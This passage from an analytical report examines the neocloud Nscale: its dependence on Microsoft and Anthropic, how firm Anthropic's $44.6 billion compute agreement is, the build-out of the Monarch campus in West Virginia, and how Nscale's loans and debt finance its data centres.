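Nvidia is a customer as well as Nscale's chip supplier and shareholder. Nscale planned to install 4,600 GB300 chips in Britain in partnership with Nvidia's cloud service, according to Fierce Network's *Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI launch Stargate UK project*. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026) put capacity leases between the two companies at $1.2 billion. Even if Nvidia is the tenant for all of that, Nvidia and Figure together account for less than $5 billion of the $15 billion. The other $10 billion or more comes from customers that The Energy Mag described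 only as other AI developers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reportedly talked to Nscale about renting computing, but Nscale did not mention it in the September filing.

### How much Nscale depends on Microsoft

In early August, Microsoft's contracts made up about 86% of Nscale's $51 billion in contracted revenue, assuming they were already worth $43.8 billion. By the end of the month, Microsoft's share had fallen to 42% because Anthropic had signed for slightly more than Microsoft. Nscale now depended on two customers instead of one. Together they made up 85% of the total, so the combined share of all other customers was about the same as before.

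The revenue Nscale has already earned is also concentrated. Microsoft provided about 73% of revenue in 2025, or some $24 million. In the first half of 2026, a single customer that Nscale declined to name provided 52%, or about $73 million. Microsoft is an obvious candidate, since its first chips at Sines were due to start operating in that period. If it was the customer, its payments grew quickly even though its share of revenue fell; otherwise, its share fell below half.

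Other neoclouds are in a similar position. 金融界 reported that Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about half of the yearly sales of Nebius, a competitor based in Amsterdam. Few companies rent tens of thousands of chips, so a neocloud that builds at this scale almost has to depend on one or two of them. But Nscale, CoreWeave and Nebius all depend on Microsoft, and if it rented less, they would be looking for new customers at the same time.

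In return, Nscale gets one of the most creditworthy customers in the world, and banks can lend against a long contract with Microsoft even when the landlord is losing money. In May, soon after Microsoft extended its Narvik contract, Nscale raised $790 million for the site, The Next Web (2026) reported. The lenders included several large Nordic banks and Norway's state export-finance agency, according to Nscale. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced a loan of up to $1.85 billion for its Texas campus, with an investment-grade rating, which means that a rating agency considers default unlikely. Nscale had lost $1.02 billion in the first six months of the year, Rijo found, so the rating can hardly be based on its own finances. Microsoft's rent probably explains much of the rating, although Nvidia has also guaranteed some of Nscale's lease payments there. Nscale had no committed financing for the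 Anthropic campus when it filed in September.

Microsoft's good credit makes it very unlikely that the company will fail to pay for computing it has received, but does not stop it from leaving before the service starts, as it did at Loughton. Microsoft has been selective about where it rents. In 2026 it ordered more at Narvik and Sines, but left Loughton, which had no power, and West Virginia, which planned to generate its own.

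Loughton was also one of the smaller sites. At the Narvik price, the Texas contract is worth about $12 billion, more than four times as much as Loughton. Nscale would lose more than a tenth of its TCV if it fell far enough behind in Texas for Microsoft to cancel.

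## How firm is Anthropic's $44.6 billion agreement?

Anthropic signed four agreements with Nscale on 25 August 2026. It is to rent about 460 megawatts of computing capacity at the Monarch campus in West Virginia for six years, for up to about $44.6 billion. Nscale will supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The service should start by late 2027, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

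The first public details came from anonymous sources. A Nscale spokesperson said the company could not confirm them, according to the trade site ITPro's *Reports*. Aker, Nscale's Norwegian shareholder, then disclosed a contract of roughly $45 billion in a regulatory announcement. Aker did not name the customer, but a Reuters source identified it as Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale itself set out the terms in its filing of 18 September.

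### What the price has to cover

The maximum works out at about $7.4 billion a year. That is $97 million per megawatt over the six years, or $16 million per megawatt each year. At the density implied by Microsoft's letter of intent for Monarch, Anthropic's building would hold around 147,000 chips, each renting for about $5.80 an hour. That is about twice the $2.70 Microsoft pays at Narvik for the previous generation. Since a Rubin chip is more powerful than its predecessor, Anthropic is not necessarily paying more for the same amount of computing.

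22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, found that Nscale and another neocloud, Lambda, had recently rented out Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic may have been the customer both times, so the matching prices may not reflect a wider market price. Anthropic had just signed a $35 billion agreement with Lambda, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that published 李's article on Nscale.

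Most of the rent will have to pay for the building and its equipment. Planning documents put the cost of Monarch's three buildings and their power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for AI chips, according to 杨, in *Anthropic再砸450亿美元，上市前加速“囤算力*. Anthropic is renting the first building, about a third of the campus. That building's share of the cost would be roughly $24 billion, with $8 billion for construction and power and $16 billion for chips.

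The chip figure looks low, perhaps because it leaves out the rest of each server. At The Information's rate of more than $50 billion per gigawatt, the servers alone would cost at least $23 billion and the whole project about $31 billion. Dina's figure of at least $30 billion still to be raised fits the higher estimate better.

If Nscale borrowed the whole $31 billion at 8% a year and repaid it in equal instalments over the six years of the contract, it would owe about $6.7 billion a year. That would leave about $700 million of Anthropic's annual rent for other expenses, including electricity, staff, repairs and tax. Electricity alone could cost $200 million a year, assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. If the project cost only $24 billion, the instalments would be about $5.2 billion a year, leaving $2.2 billion for those expenses.

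Nscale could ease the burden by repaying the money for the building and generators more slowly, because both will outlast the contract. It has less freedom with the chips, which will be several generations old by the time the contract ends.

### What "up to" means

Anthropic would presumably owe the full $44.6 billion only if Nscale delivered all the capacity and kept it running for the whole term. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) explained that the amount Nscale expects to collect depends on delivery and service availability. In early September, The Energy Mag had noted that Nscale was not disclosing how much of its total contract value was subject to such conditions. The filing partly answers this, since the Anthropic agreements alone make up 43% of the total.

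Nscale could lose the contract if it misses the agreements' milestones or fails to meet their strict standards for continuous supply, 李 reported. A milestone is a step that Nscale must complete by a certain date, such as having an agreed number of megawatts ready. The supply standards matter once the machines are running. If Anthropic's payments fall in proportion to downtime, each percentage point of downtime costs Nscale about $74 million a year, a tenth of what it would have left after loan payments in the more expensive case. Downtime is a greater risk at Monarch than at most sites because the campus will have no grid supply to fall back on.

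Under one of the four agreements, Anthropic owes nothing until it has accepted a block of capacity, so Nscale cannot use Anthropic's money to build that block. Any deposit under the other three agreements must be small compared with the project's cost, given how much Nscale still had to raise in November.

Anthropic can more easily leave another contract of almost the same size. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years, to use two data centres. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the terms from SpaceX's Form S-1, which allow either side to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. The right to leave Nscale that 李 described, however, depends on Nscale failing to do something it promised.

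Nscale's contract is firmer in that respect, but SpaceX already has machines to rent out. If neither side gives notice, SpaceX will have collected more than $20 billion from Anthropic by late 2027, when Nscale's first chips at Monarch are due to start operating.

### If the money or the building is late

Nscale has to pay for generators, construction and chips before Anthropic pays any rent on them. Service is due to start in late 2027, so Nscale needs much of the money during that year, and in September it had no binding commitments for it. A loan that arrives six months late could easily delay the building by six months. The project could also be delayed even if the money arrives on time. According to 李, Nscale acknowledged in its filing that Nvidia's newest chips might arrive late despite the two companies' close relationship.

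Suppose Nscale promises Anthropic a quarter of the capacity, 115 megawatts, for 1 January 2028 but finishes it six months late, on 1 July. This tranche costs about $7.8 billion to build, at the higher estimate, and should bring in about $1.9 billion a year. Anthropic's six-year term doesn't begin until it accepts the tranche, so it owes nothing for those six months, and Nscale's income in 2028 is about $930 million lower than planned. Nscale recovers that rent in 2034, when the postponed term ends, but it has paid about $310 million of interest during the delay, while the machines earned nothing. It may also owe Anthropic a penalty.

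If the delay runs past the contract's deadline, Anthropic may cancel the tranche. If it does, TCV falls by about $11 billion, and Nscale must find another customer for equipment it has largely paid for.

While computing is scarce, Anthropic would probably rather wait than cancel, and if it did cancel, another customer might take the machines at a similar price. Anthropic has already replaced Microsoft as Nscale's customer at Monarch, though Google turned down the capacity first (The Next Web, *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*, 2026).

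Anthropic would have most reason to cancel if rents fell, which is also when Nscale could least afford to lose the contract. If the going rate dropped to $12 million per megawatt a year, Anthropic could cancel a late tranche and rent the same computing elsewhere for a quarter less. Nscale would then get about $1.4 billion a year for the tranche from a new customer, less than the $1.7 billion it owed in loan payments.

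If Nscale never raised the money, Anthropic would pay nothing and look for its 460 megawatts elsewhere. Nscale would lose what it had spent on the building, except for anything it could sell or use for another customer.

### Anthropic's own account, and its ability to pay

Anthropic's prospectus for its own stock market listing, which became public in October, describes extensive commitments to Nscale, according to Resvoll (2026) in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*. Nscale and Aker both benefit if investors think the contract is large and certain. Anthropic has less reason to exaggerate it, because the contract is an expense for its future shareholders. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence than Nscale's that Anthropic considers itself bound.

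A buyer and a seller can correctly put different values on the same contract. Nscale reports the most that Anthropic could pay. A buyer that counted only the payments it couldn't avoid would get a smaller number, and it could leave out capacity it could still cancel.

Anthropic does not have Microsoft's long record of profits, so its ability to pay $7.4 billion a year depends more on how its business grows. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, Yang reported, which should make it easier to raise money. In an example for 2026, 22V Research assumes that Anthropic has an average of 2 gigawatts of chips, keeps them 60% busy and sells half of the output to customers for $1.75 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic would then take in $45 billion a year, or $22.5 million per megawatt, compared with the $16 million per megawatt that Nscale is to charge.

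That margin would disappear if the token price fell to $1.00 per million and nothing else changed, because Anthropic would earn less than $13 million per megawatt, too little to cover Nscale's rent. 22V Research expects newer chips, including Vera Rubin, to produce enough extra tokens to make up the difference. In its example for a later year, Anthropic earns more than $200 billion on 7 gigawatts at the lower token price, or about $29 million per megawatt. These examples only illustrate the possible scale, but they suggest that Anthropic can afford the rent if the new chips are as productive as 22V Research assumes. Even if they are not, Anthropic must pay the agreed rent, provided Nscale meets its own obligations.

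### Talks on a second building

In October, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another deal. A person familiar with the talks told CNBC that it would cover a 460-megawatt data centre in West Virginia and could be worth about $45 billion. This would be in addition to the first $44.6 billion agreement (Holloway, 2026, *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*). The price per megawatt would be practically the same as in the first agreement. Monarch has room for it, since the plans include two more buildings, with servers due to receive power from 2028.

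Nscale and Anthropic do not seem to have signed the agreement. Neither company had announced one by 20 October, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic declined to comment. Nscale's November total was also far too low to include a second contract of that size. In early December, Eastmoney still put the Anthropic contract at $44.6 billion when it reported that the listing had been delayed.

A second agreement would raise Nscale's total to about $150 billion, and Anthropic would account for almost 60% of it. Nscale would also have to pay for another building, probably at a similar cost, before it had financed the first. The talks suggest that Anthropic still wanted computing capacity at Monarch two months after signing, but they aren't binding. Nscale's talks with OpenAI about Narvik and with Microsoft and Google about Monarch came to nothing.

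### A firm order, or one that depends on money not yet raised?

Anthropic's demand for computing is the best reason to regard the agreements as a firm order. The company said in 2026 that growing use of its Claude models was straining its infrastructure, and it has since announced agreements with SpaceX, Google and the chip makers AMD and Broadcom. Its other orders include $50 billion with Fluidstack, another computing supplier, and $10 billion with Volta, which is to provide a data centre in Norway. In early September Wallstreetcn put the computing that Anthropic had secured over 11 months at $517 billion. A company buying at that rate is unlikely to refuse a finished data centre with the latest chips, particularly if it has already planned its products around them.

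But Anthropic has spread its orders so widely that it could manage without Nscale. The $44.6 billion is about 9% of what it had secured by September. If Monarch failed, Nscale would lose its largest customer, and Anthropic would have to replace that 9%, probably at short notice and perhaps at a higher price.

On the less favourable reading, the agreement has a circular problem. Nscale hopes to borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, but Anthropic has promised to pay only for capacity that Nscale cannot build without borrowing. Power station developers often face the same problem and overcome it by convincing lenders that they will finish on time. Nscale has to do this for a building with almost twice the capacity that Microsoft has contracted for in Texas, and for a power plant to run it. Shareholders, and perhaps lenders, were also becoming more cautious about the industry's debts. CNBC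 reported that CoreWeave's shares had fallen by 28% and Nebius's by 27% in the month before 20 October, amid worries about heavy borrowing.

The evidence so far better supports the less favourable reading of the agreements. Anthropic has good reasons to want the computing capacity, and the known terms do not let it withdraw just because its plans change. But Anthropic does not have to pay until Nscale has built something, and as of September Nscale had no binding promise of the money to build it. Without the Anthropic agreements, Nscale's total contracted revenue at the end of August would have been $58.8 billion, not far above the $51 billion in its pitch to investors earlier that month.

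## How much of the promised capacity has been built?

On 31 August 2026, Nscale had about 55 megawatts of data-centre capacity running, 4% of the total it had running or under contract. By mid-November it had doubled the number of chips in service to about 50,000, but it had promised customers nine times as many.

### Running, contracted and planned

Press reports often confuse the capacity Nscale is already running with the capacity it has promised or hopes to build. Active and contracted capacity includes unfinished data centres if a customer has signed for them. The power pipeline is about 10 gigawatts of electricity that Nscale says it owns or controls for future sites, and most of it has no building or customer. Most of the pipeline would come from the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which could reach 8 gigawatts.

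| Measure | Early August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity running | – | 55 MW | not disclosed |
| Active and contracted capacity | 831 MW | 1,370 MW | 1,370 MW |
| Chips running | about 25,000 | about 25,000 | about 50,000 |
| Active and contracted chips | nearly 289,000 | about 461,000 | about 461,000 |
| Sites running | – | 5 | 7 |

ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) takes the November figures and the 55 megawatts from Nscale's prospectuses.

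In August The Next Web gave the 831 megawatts as Nscale's capacity "today", but the figure must include both active and contracted capacity. Divided among the 25,000 working chips, it would be 33 kilowatts per chip, more than ten times what a chip needs. Divided among the 289,000 active and contracted chips, it is a more plausible 2.9 kilowatts per chip, close to the 3.0 kilowatts calculated from the figures for 31 August.

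Nscale's total of 461,000 "active and contracted" chips includes the ones already running. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, wrote that Nscale had deployed 25,000 chips and had "another" 461,000 on its books, which counts the deployed chips twice.

That count rose by about 172,000 in August. At the density planned for Monarch, Anthropic's building accounts for about 147,000 of the increase, leaving about 25,000 for other customers. According to Deutscher, the robot maker Figure may rent up to 100,000 chips, so Nscale can have counted only a fraction of that maximum. The count was still about 461,000 in November, after Microsoft left the Loughton project in Britain. This supports the earlier evidence that Nscale had already stopped counting the Loughton chips.

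Nscale did not disclose how many megawatts were running in November. The chips in service in August used about 2.2 kilowatts each. If the new ones use between 2.2 and 3.0 kilowatts each, the total in November was between 110 and 130 megawatts, still less than a tenth of the capacity under contract.

### From an empty site to a paying customer

A data-centre developer starts by buying or leasing a site, applying for permits and asking the grid operator for a connection. To supply hundreds of megawatts, the operator may have to build a substation or strengthen power lines far from the site. If the developer builds its own power plant instead, it needs generators, fuel and an air pollution permit.

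Contractors level the ground and build drains and roads, which builders call civil work. Then they put up the building and install transformers, other electrical equipment and cooling. Older data centres blow cold air past the servers, but a rack that draws 130 kilowatts gives off so much heat that engineers usually pipe liquid to the chips.

The chips are installed near the end because they cost the most and lose value while they sit idle. Technicians connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on the same job, then run them at full power to find faulty parts. The customer then runs its own tests and, under a contract like Anthropic's, starts paying only when it accepts the machines.

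Some of this work can overlap. For example, Nscale can order generators before it has a permit, and have sections of a building made in a factory while contractors prepare the ground. But it cannot test chips without electricity, and power usually causes the longest delays. Loughton is an extreme case. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that the grid could not supply enough power for the site. Money does little to shorten such a wait, because the developer depends on a grid operator with many other projects to connect. Chips can also be late, especially when Nvidia introduces a new generation, but more often by months than by years.

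### Norway, Portugal and Texas

Deutscher reported that the five sites running in September were in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and that Nscale was working on 11 more projects. Four of the buildings were colocation sites, where Nscale shares space with other companies. Deutscher seems to mean four of the five running sites, which would leave Nscale with only one working data centre of its own, presumably Glomfjord in Norway.

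SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Glomfjord had 30 megawatts in September 2025. The 60 megawatts in earlier reports may have been the power available to the site, since all five running sites had only 55 megawatts in total a year later.

Nscale's other Norwegian site, Narvik, is much larger. SiliconANGLE gave its planned size as 520 megawatts, while Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* said Nscale had designed it for 230. The larger figure probably includes a later expansion. At 3 kilowatts a chip, the roughly 82,000 chips Microsoft has ordered there would need nearly 250 megawatts, so Microsoft has taken practically all of the smaller design. In mid-November Nscale had about 50,000 chips running across all its data centres, half the number it had originally aimed to have at Narvik alone by the end of 2026.

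Nscale had chips running in Portugal by September. Microsoft's first order there, at Sines, was due early in the year. Microsoft's second order at Sines, due in late 2027, would need about 200 megawatts, the full capacity of the second building planned at the site.

The Texas campus, in Ward County, seems to have started late. Nscale had promised Microsoft the first chips there in the third quarter of 2026, but it did not close the loans for installing chips in Texas and at a smaller site in North Carolina until 31 August. It had no American data centre running when it filed in September. Texas may be one of the two sites that opened between then and mid-November. Narvik may be another, since Microsoft's first chips there were also due in 2026.

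Microsoft also appears to have switched at least some of its Texas order, originally about 104,000 GB300 chips, to newer Vera Rubins. The Next Web reported that 194,000 of the 289,000 chips Nscale was running or had promised in early August were Vera Rubins. Microsoft's later orders at Narvik and Sines account for about 96,000 of these. Texas is the only other announced order from that time large enough to account for most of the rest, and Deutscher reported that some of its racks would hold Rubin chips. Nscale can probably charge more rent for the newer chips, but they became available later. It switched on its first Vera Rubin servers only in November, at a site it did not name, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

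### Monarch's buildings and power plant

Anthropic's building at the Monarch campus accounts for a third of the capacity Nscale has running or under contract. The 2,250-acre campus is north of Point Pleasant, a town on the Ohio River.

Nscale's plan is at least the third for the site. *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by the energy and data-centre project tracker Cleanview, says the developer Fidelis New Energy announced a 1-gigawatt campus running on hydrogen in August 2023. Fidelis relaunched it in January 2026 as an 8-gigawatt campus running on natural gas, under the name American Intelligence & Power Corporation. Two months later, Nscale announced that it was buying that company, and it took on the Fidelis team. The team is experienced, but in almost three years it had not built a data centre at the site.

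The first phase would have three H-shaped buildings, one of them on the runway of a former airport. Ross described the design in *Point Pleasant data center*, drawing on Nscale's permit application. Each building would have four wings, each powered by 72 gas generators. The 864 generators would produce 2.5 megawatts each, or 2.16 gigawatts in total. They are piston engines, like those in trucks and ships, rather than the turbines found in most large gas power stations. Another 120 engines, mostly diesel, would provide emergency power and do jobs such as pumping water in a fire.

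The 2 gigawatts Nscale expects by the first half of 2028 is therefore the power plant's output, and the computers would use much less. Each building would have 720 megawatts of generators, while Anthropic is renting 460 megawatts of computing in the first. With a tenth added for cooling, that building would need about 506 megawatts, leaving about 85 generators spare. Three buildings of that size would hold about 1.4 gigawatts of computing, close to the 1.35 gigawatts Microsoft had considered renting. At the same ratio of computing to generating capacity, the 8 gigawatts planned for 2031 would support about 5 gigawatts of computing.

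Monarch needs those spares because it has no grid connection. The engines are also small, so the campus loses only 2.5 megawatts when one breaks down. The campus must also handle sharp changes in power demand, which can happen within seconds when thousands of AI chips start or stop work at once. The Caterpillar engines can go from zero to full power in about seven seconds, according to the company, and batteries are meant to cover faster swings.

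American Intelligence & Power ordered 2 gigawatts of these engines in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. If deliveries are evenly spaced, about 72 engines would arrive each month, enough for one wing. The first building could have all its generators by early 2027, well before Anthropic's service is due to start. Nscale also needs a way to bring in fuel. Cleanview reported that the utility Hope Gas planned a 30-mile pipeline to the campus. The state was still reviewing pipeline permits in June, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026).

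### Permits and neighbours

Nscale applied to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection for a construction permit on 20 April 2026. Morgan King of the WV Citizen Action Group, which has raised concerns about the project, told Ross that the department first checks that the application is complete, then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit. King said the public has 30 days to comment on the draft, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency also takes part.

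In its preliminary review, the department found that the power plant could meet air-quality requirements but classed it as a major source of hazardous air pollutants. The plant could emit about 619 short tons of them a year, including 299 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Under federal law, 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant is enough for that classification. In *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, a commentary published on 1 December, Meadows (2026) cited only the preliminary review and still called the plant "proposed". The department had therefore probably not issued the final permit by then, more than seven months after Nscale applied. If Nscale needs that permit to install the engines, it could receive hundreds of them before it is allowed to use them.

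In November the Sierra Club, an environmental group, named Monarch as a likely major source of pollution (West Virginia Public Broadcasting, *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter*, 2026). Meadows objected that the group had ranked the campus by its maximum possible emissions before it had emitted anything. Nick Preservati, who runs the state's energy office, said existing power plants already emit similar amounts. Pollution remains a concern despite these points because the engines would have to run around the clock to supply the data centre, though emissions should be below the maximum if many of the engines are spares.

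People living next to the site have complained about dust from the earthworks in the spring. *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding* (Schulz, 2026) reported that in July the department found rain had overwhelmed the site's drainage and erosion controls, which contributed to flooding in a neighbouring residential area. There is also a dispute over a group of American chestnut trees, a species that a fungus has nearly wiped out. The governor's office plans to move the trees in late 2027, but a forest pathologist said the move would kill them, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026). Nscale says it never planned to cut them down.

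The state government strongly supports the project. A state law on microgrids, small power networks that can run independently, allows Monarch to generate its own electricity. Nscale's chief power officer, Dan Shapiro, said in April that staying off the grid would protect other customers from higher bills (Hamilton, 2026, *ai data center aims for 2027 launch 700 permanent jobs*). The state treasurer's office estimates that Monarch and a second planned data centre could bring local schools about $90 million a year. West Virginia has continued to develop data centres while residents and local governments have demanded more oversight (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*). Local opposition seems more likely to delay Monarch or win stricter conditions than to stop it.

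### Monarch's timetable

Reports have given several opening dates for Monarch. Cleanview cited an Nscale forecast of January 2027 and other reports of early 2028. January 2027 is no longer realistic because the last generators are not due until August 2027. The other dates are compatible if Nscale opens Anthropic's building in late 2027 and completes the 2 gigawatts in the first half of 2028.

Contractors began preparing the ground in April 2026, and Cleanview confirmed from satellite images that they had cleared land. In September they were still doing civil work. The site manager, Jason Bechtle, said they were "nearing the point where we'll be going vertical" (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*). That left about 15 months to put up a building, install its power plant, cooling and about 147,000 chips, and get Anthropic to accept the chips.

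ServerNews reported that on 29 September Anthropic used a right to seek capacity in a second building, which gave the two companies 60 days to negotiate. Signing a deal would give Anthropic 15 working days to ask for the third building as well. The 60 days ended on 28 November, apparently without a deal. Even a signed deal would add to active and contracted capacity long before it added to running capacity.

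### Can Nscale deliver on time?

In September, The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called Nscale a "puny" newcomer among neoclouds and argued that its unbuilt sites weakened the case for the listing. The filing supported that argument, since 96% of the capacity Nscale had running or under contract was not yet operating.

Nscale's best evidence that it can deliver the promised capacity is its progress over the next ten weeks or so, when it opened two sites and installed as many chips as it had in its whole history before then. It also got its first Vera Rubin servers running, which matters because most of its remaining orders seem to be for those chips.

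Nscale would have to work much faster to meet its contracts. It added about 10,000 chips a month in the autumn and had about 411,000 left to install. At that pace, it would finish in the spring of 2030. To finish by the end of 2027, when most of the large announced orders are due to have started, it would need to add about 30,000 a month. Tripling the pace is possible if the buildings are ready, because installation is uneven and a company can fill a finished building quickly.

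Nscale has the least experience with constructing buildings. If four of its first five sites were in shared buildings, it has mostly installed chips where someone else had already provided the power and cooling. At Monarch it has to provide both, for a building with more than eight times the capacity of those five sites combined. Its progress in the autumn is therefore better evidence that it can fill the remaining space at Narvik or Sines than that it can open Monarch in late 2027.

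## How would the data centres be paid for?

Nscale has to buy chips and equip buildings before its customers owe any rent. Its shareholders had put in about $3.3 billion by March 2026. Since then Nscale has turned mainly to lenders, who expect it to repay them from its customers' rent.

### How a neocloud borrows against a contract

Suppose again that a customer agrees to rent a cluster for six years at $1 billion a year, this time without a deposit. The neocloud's servers cost $3 billion, and its building lease, electricity and staff cost $200 million a year.

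The neocloud usually sets up a separate company for the project. This company holds the customer contract, owns the servers and borrows the money. It has no other business, so trouble at the neocloud's other sites should not affect its lenders. In return, the lenders normally have no claim on the rest of the neocloud if the project fails, unless the neocloud has guaranteed the loan.

The lenders agree to provide $2.4 billion, or 80% of the cost of the servers, and the neocloud puts in the other $600 million. As security, the lenders take a claim on the servers and on the customer's payments. They often require the customer to pay into an account that the lenders control. The project company uses that money to pay its running costs, then the loan instalment, and the rest goes to the neocloud.

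The project company receives the $2.4 billion in portions as the equipment arrives. This is a delayed-draw loan, in which the lenders commit the full sum at signing. Nscale's first large loan, for $1.4 billion in February 2026, had the same structure, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. The structure saves the borrower interest on money it does not need yet and keeps the lenders from paying for chips that never arrive.

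Repayment starts once the customer is paying rent. If the loan runs for five years at 6% interest, equal yearly instalments come to about $570 million each. After running costs and the instalment, the neocloud has $230 million a year left. In the sixth year, with the loan repaid, it keeps $800 million.

The interest rate depends largely on the customer's credit because the customer's rent repays the loan. If the customer were a young company that might run out of money, the lenders might ask for 11%. The instalments would then be about $650 million a year, and the neocloud would keep only $150 million. The lenders might also cap the instalments at $570 million. They would then lend only $2.1 billion, and the neocloud would have to put in $900 million of its own money instead of $600 million.

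Nscale tried to raise money this way before it had a large contract. In April 2025, it was seeking about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). It cannot have borrowed much of the $1.8 billion in debt it sought, since its total debt at the end of 2025 was less than $80 million. Nscale took out the large loans in 2026, after Microsoft had signed its contract.

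### If the customer leaves or the chips lose value

The resale value of the chips matters to the lenders mainly if the customer leaves, because the chips are then most of what the lenders can sell. The table compares the invented loan with two possible paths for the value of the servers.

| Years of service | Loan still owed ($ billion) | Server value, falling evenly to zero over six years ($ billion) | Server value, falling 40% a year ($ billion) |
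|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the servers lose value evenly, the lenders can always sell them for more than the remaining debt. If the value falls by 40% a year and the customer leaves after two years, the lenders are short by more than $400 million. Lenders have assumed the chips will be useful for five to six years, but they could lose value sooner. Todorova, writing for Leverage Shares, an issuer of investment products, listed this among the risks for Nscale's future shareholders.

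The project company would probably look for another customer before its lenders sold anything. It needs $770 million a year to cover running costs and instalments, so it could accept a rent 23% below the original. If the rent were any lower, the neocloud would have to add money or hand the project over to the lenders. If it handed the project over, it would lose its $600 million and all the income it had expected from the contract, but its other sites could carry on.

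A project that fails before service starts is worse for both sides, because the borrower may already have drawn money for chips and has no rent to repay the loan. Lenders therefore examine the construction schedule and the power supply as well as the customer.

### Nscale's loans and credit line

Data Centre Review distinguished three kinds of borrowing that Nscale arranged in the first seven months of 2026. The February loan pays for chips in several countries, the Narvik financing pays for one site, and Nscale can use the revolving credit line wherever it needs to. A company can draw on a revolving line, repay it and draw again, which helps cover bills due before money from a project loan or a customer's rent arrives. Two more delayed-draw loans followed on 31 August.

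| Agreed in 2026 | Type of financing | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Delayed-draw loan secured on chips | $1.4 billion | Clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain |
| May | Project loan | $790 million | Narvik, Norway |
| July | Revolving credit line | $900 million | General use |
| 31 August | Delayed-draw loan | $1.85 billion | Ward County, Texas |
| 31 August | Delayed-draw loan | $1.2 billion | Madison, North Carolina |
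| September | Convertible notes | more than $3 billion | Not tied to one site |

The loans and the credit line add up to about $6.1 billion. Deutscher put the debt Nscale had raised by mid-September lower, at more than $4.6 billion before the convertible notes. She may have left out one of the loans, or Nscale may have replaced one with another.

Dell, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, also finances Nscale. Manufacturers commonly let large buyers pay for equipment over several years, and Dell's financing is probably of this kind. The amount is not public.

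The $1.85 billion Texas loan is small for the project it supports. Microsoft originally ordered about 104,000 chips there, so the loan comes to roughly $18,000 per chip. The planning documents for Monarch imply a cost of more than $100,000 per Rubin chip. The GB300s in Microsoft's original order are presumably cheaper, but $18,000 would probably still cover only a fraction of their cost. The rest has to come from Microsoft's deposits, Dell, Nscale's own money or further loans. Nscale may therefore need more financing even for its Microsoft sites, which are the easiest to borrow against.

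### From $78.9 million of debt to $5.5 billion

Dina reported that Nscale's total debt was $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June 2026. By June, Nscale had signed the February and Narvik loans, which together allowed it to borrow up to $2.2 billion, but it had drawn hardly any of that money.

Three months later, the debt was 40 times as large. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reported $5.5163 billion of debt and $3.5759 billion of cash on 30 September. Nscale called both numbers preliminary, and its auditor, KPMG, had not reviewed them.

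Much of the jump came from the convertible notes. Nscale agreed to sell about $3.1 billion of them in September, but $1 billion of Nvidia's purchase was not due until mid-November, and accounts differ on whether the $3.1 billion includes that money. If the other note money had arrived by the end of September, investors had paid in between $2.1 billion and $3.1 billion. That leaves $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion of other debt. Nearly all of this other debt would be new since June, which fits the number of chips Nscale was installing in the autumn.

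Nscale had not yet spent most of what it had borrowed. It had enough cash to repay almost two-thirds of its debt, which would have left about $1.9 billion owing. But the loans are for particular projects, and Nscale presumably raised the cash to spend on construction.

In September, 金融界 reported that Nscale had more than $8 billion of liabilities at the end of August, not counting Dell's financing, but did not break the figure down. That is higher than the $5.5 billion of debt a month later, although Nscale borrowed a great deal in between.

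The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Debt is money a company has borrowed, whereas liabilities are everything it owes, including customers' deposits, unpaid bills for chips, and long leases. Accounting rules generally require a company to record a long lease as a liability when it gains the use of the building.

If the $8 billion is an ordinary total of liabilities, at most about $3.4 billion of it was debt, unless Nscale repaid loans in September. The other $4.6 billion or more would be deposits, leases, bills and similar items. The $8 billion may instead include loans that Nscale had signed but not drawn. In either case, an investor who looked only at the $5.5 billion would underestimate what Nscale has to pay.

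### The convertible financing

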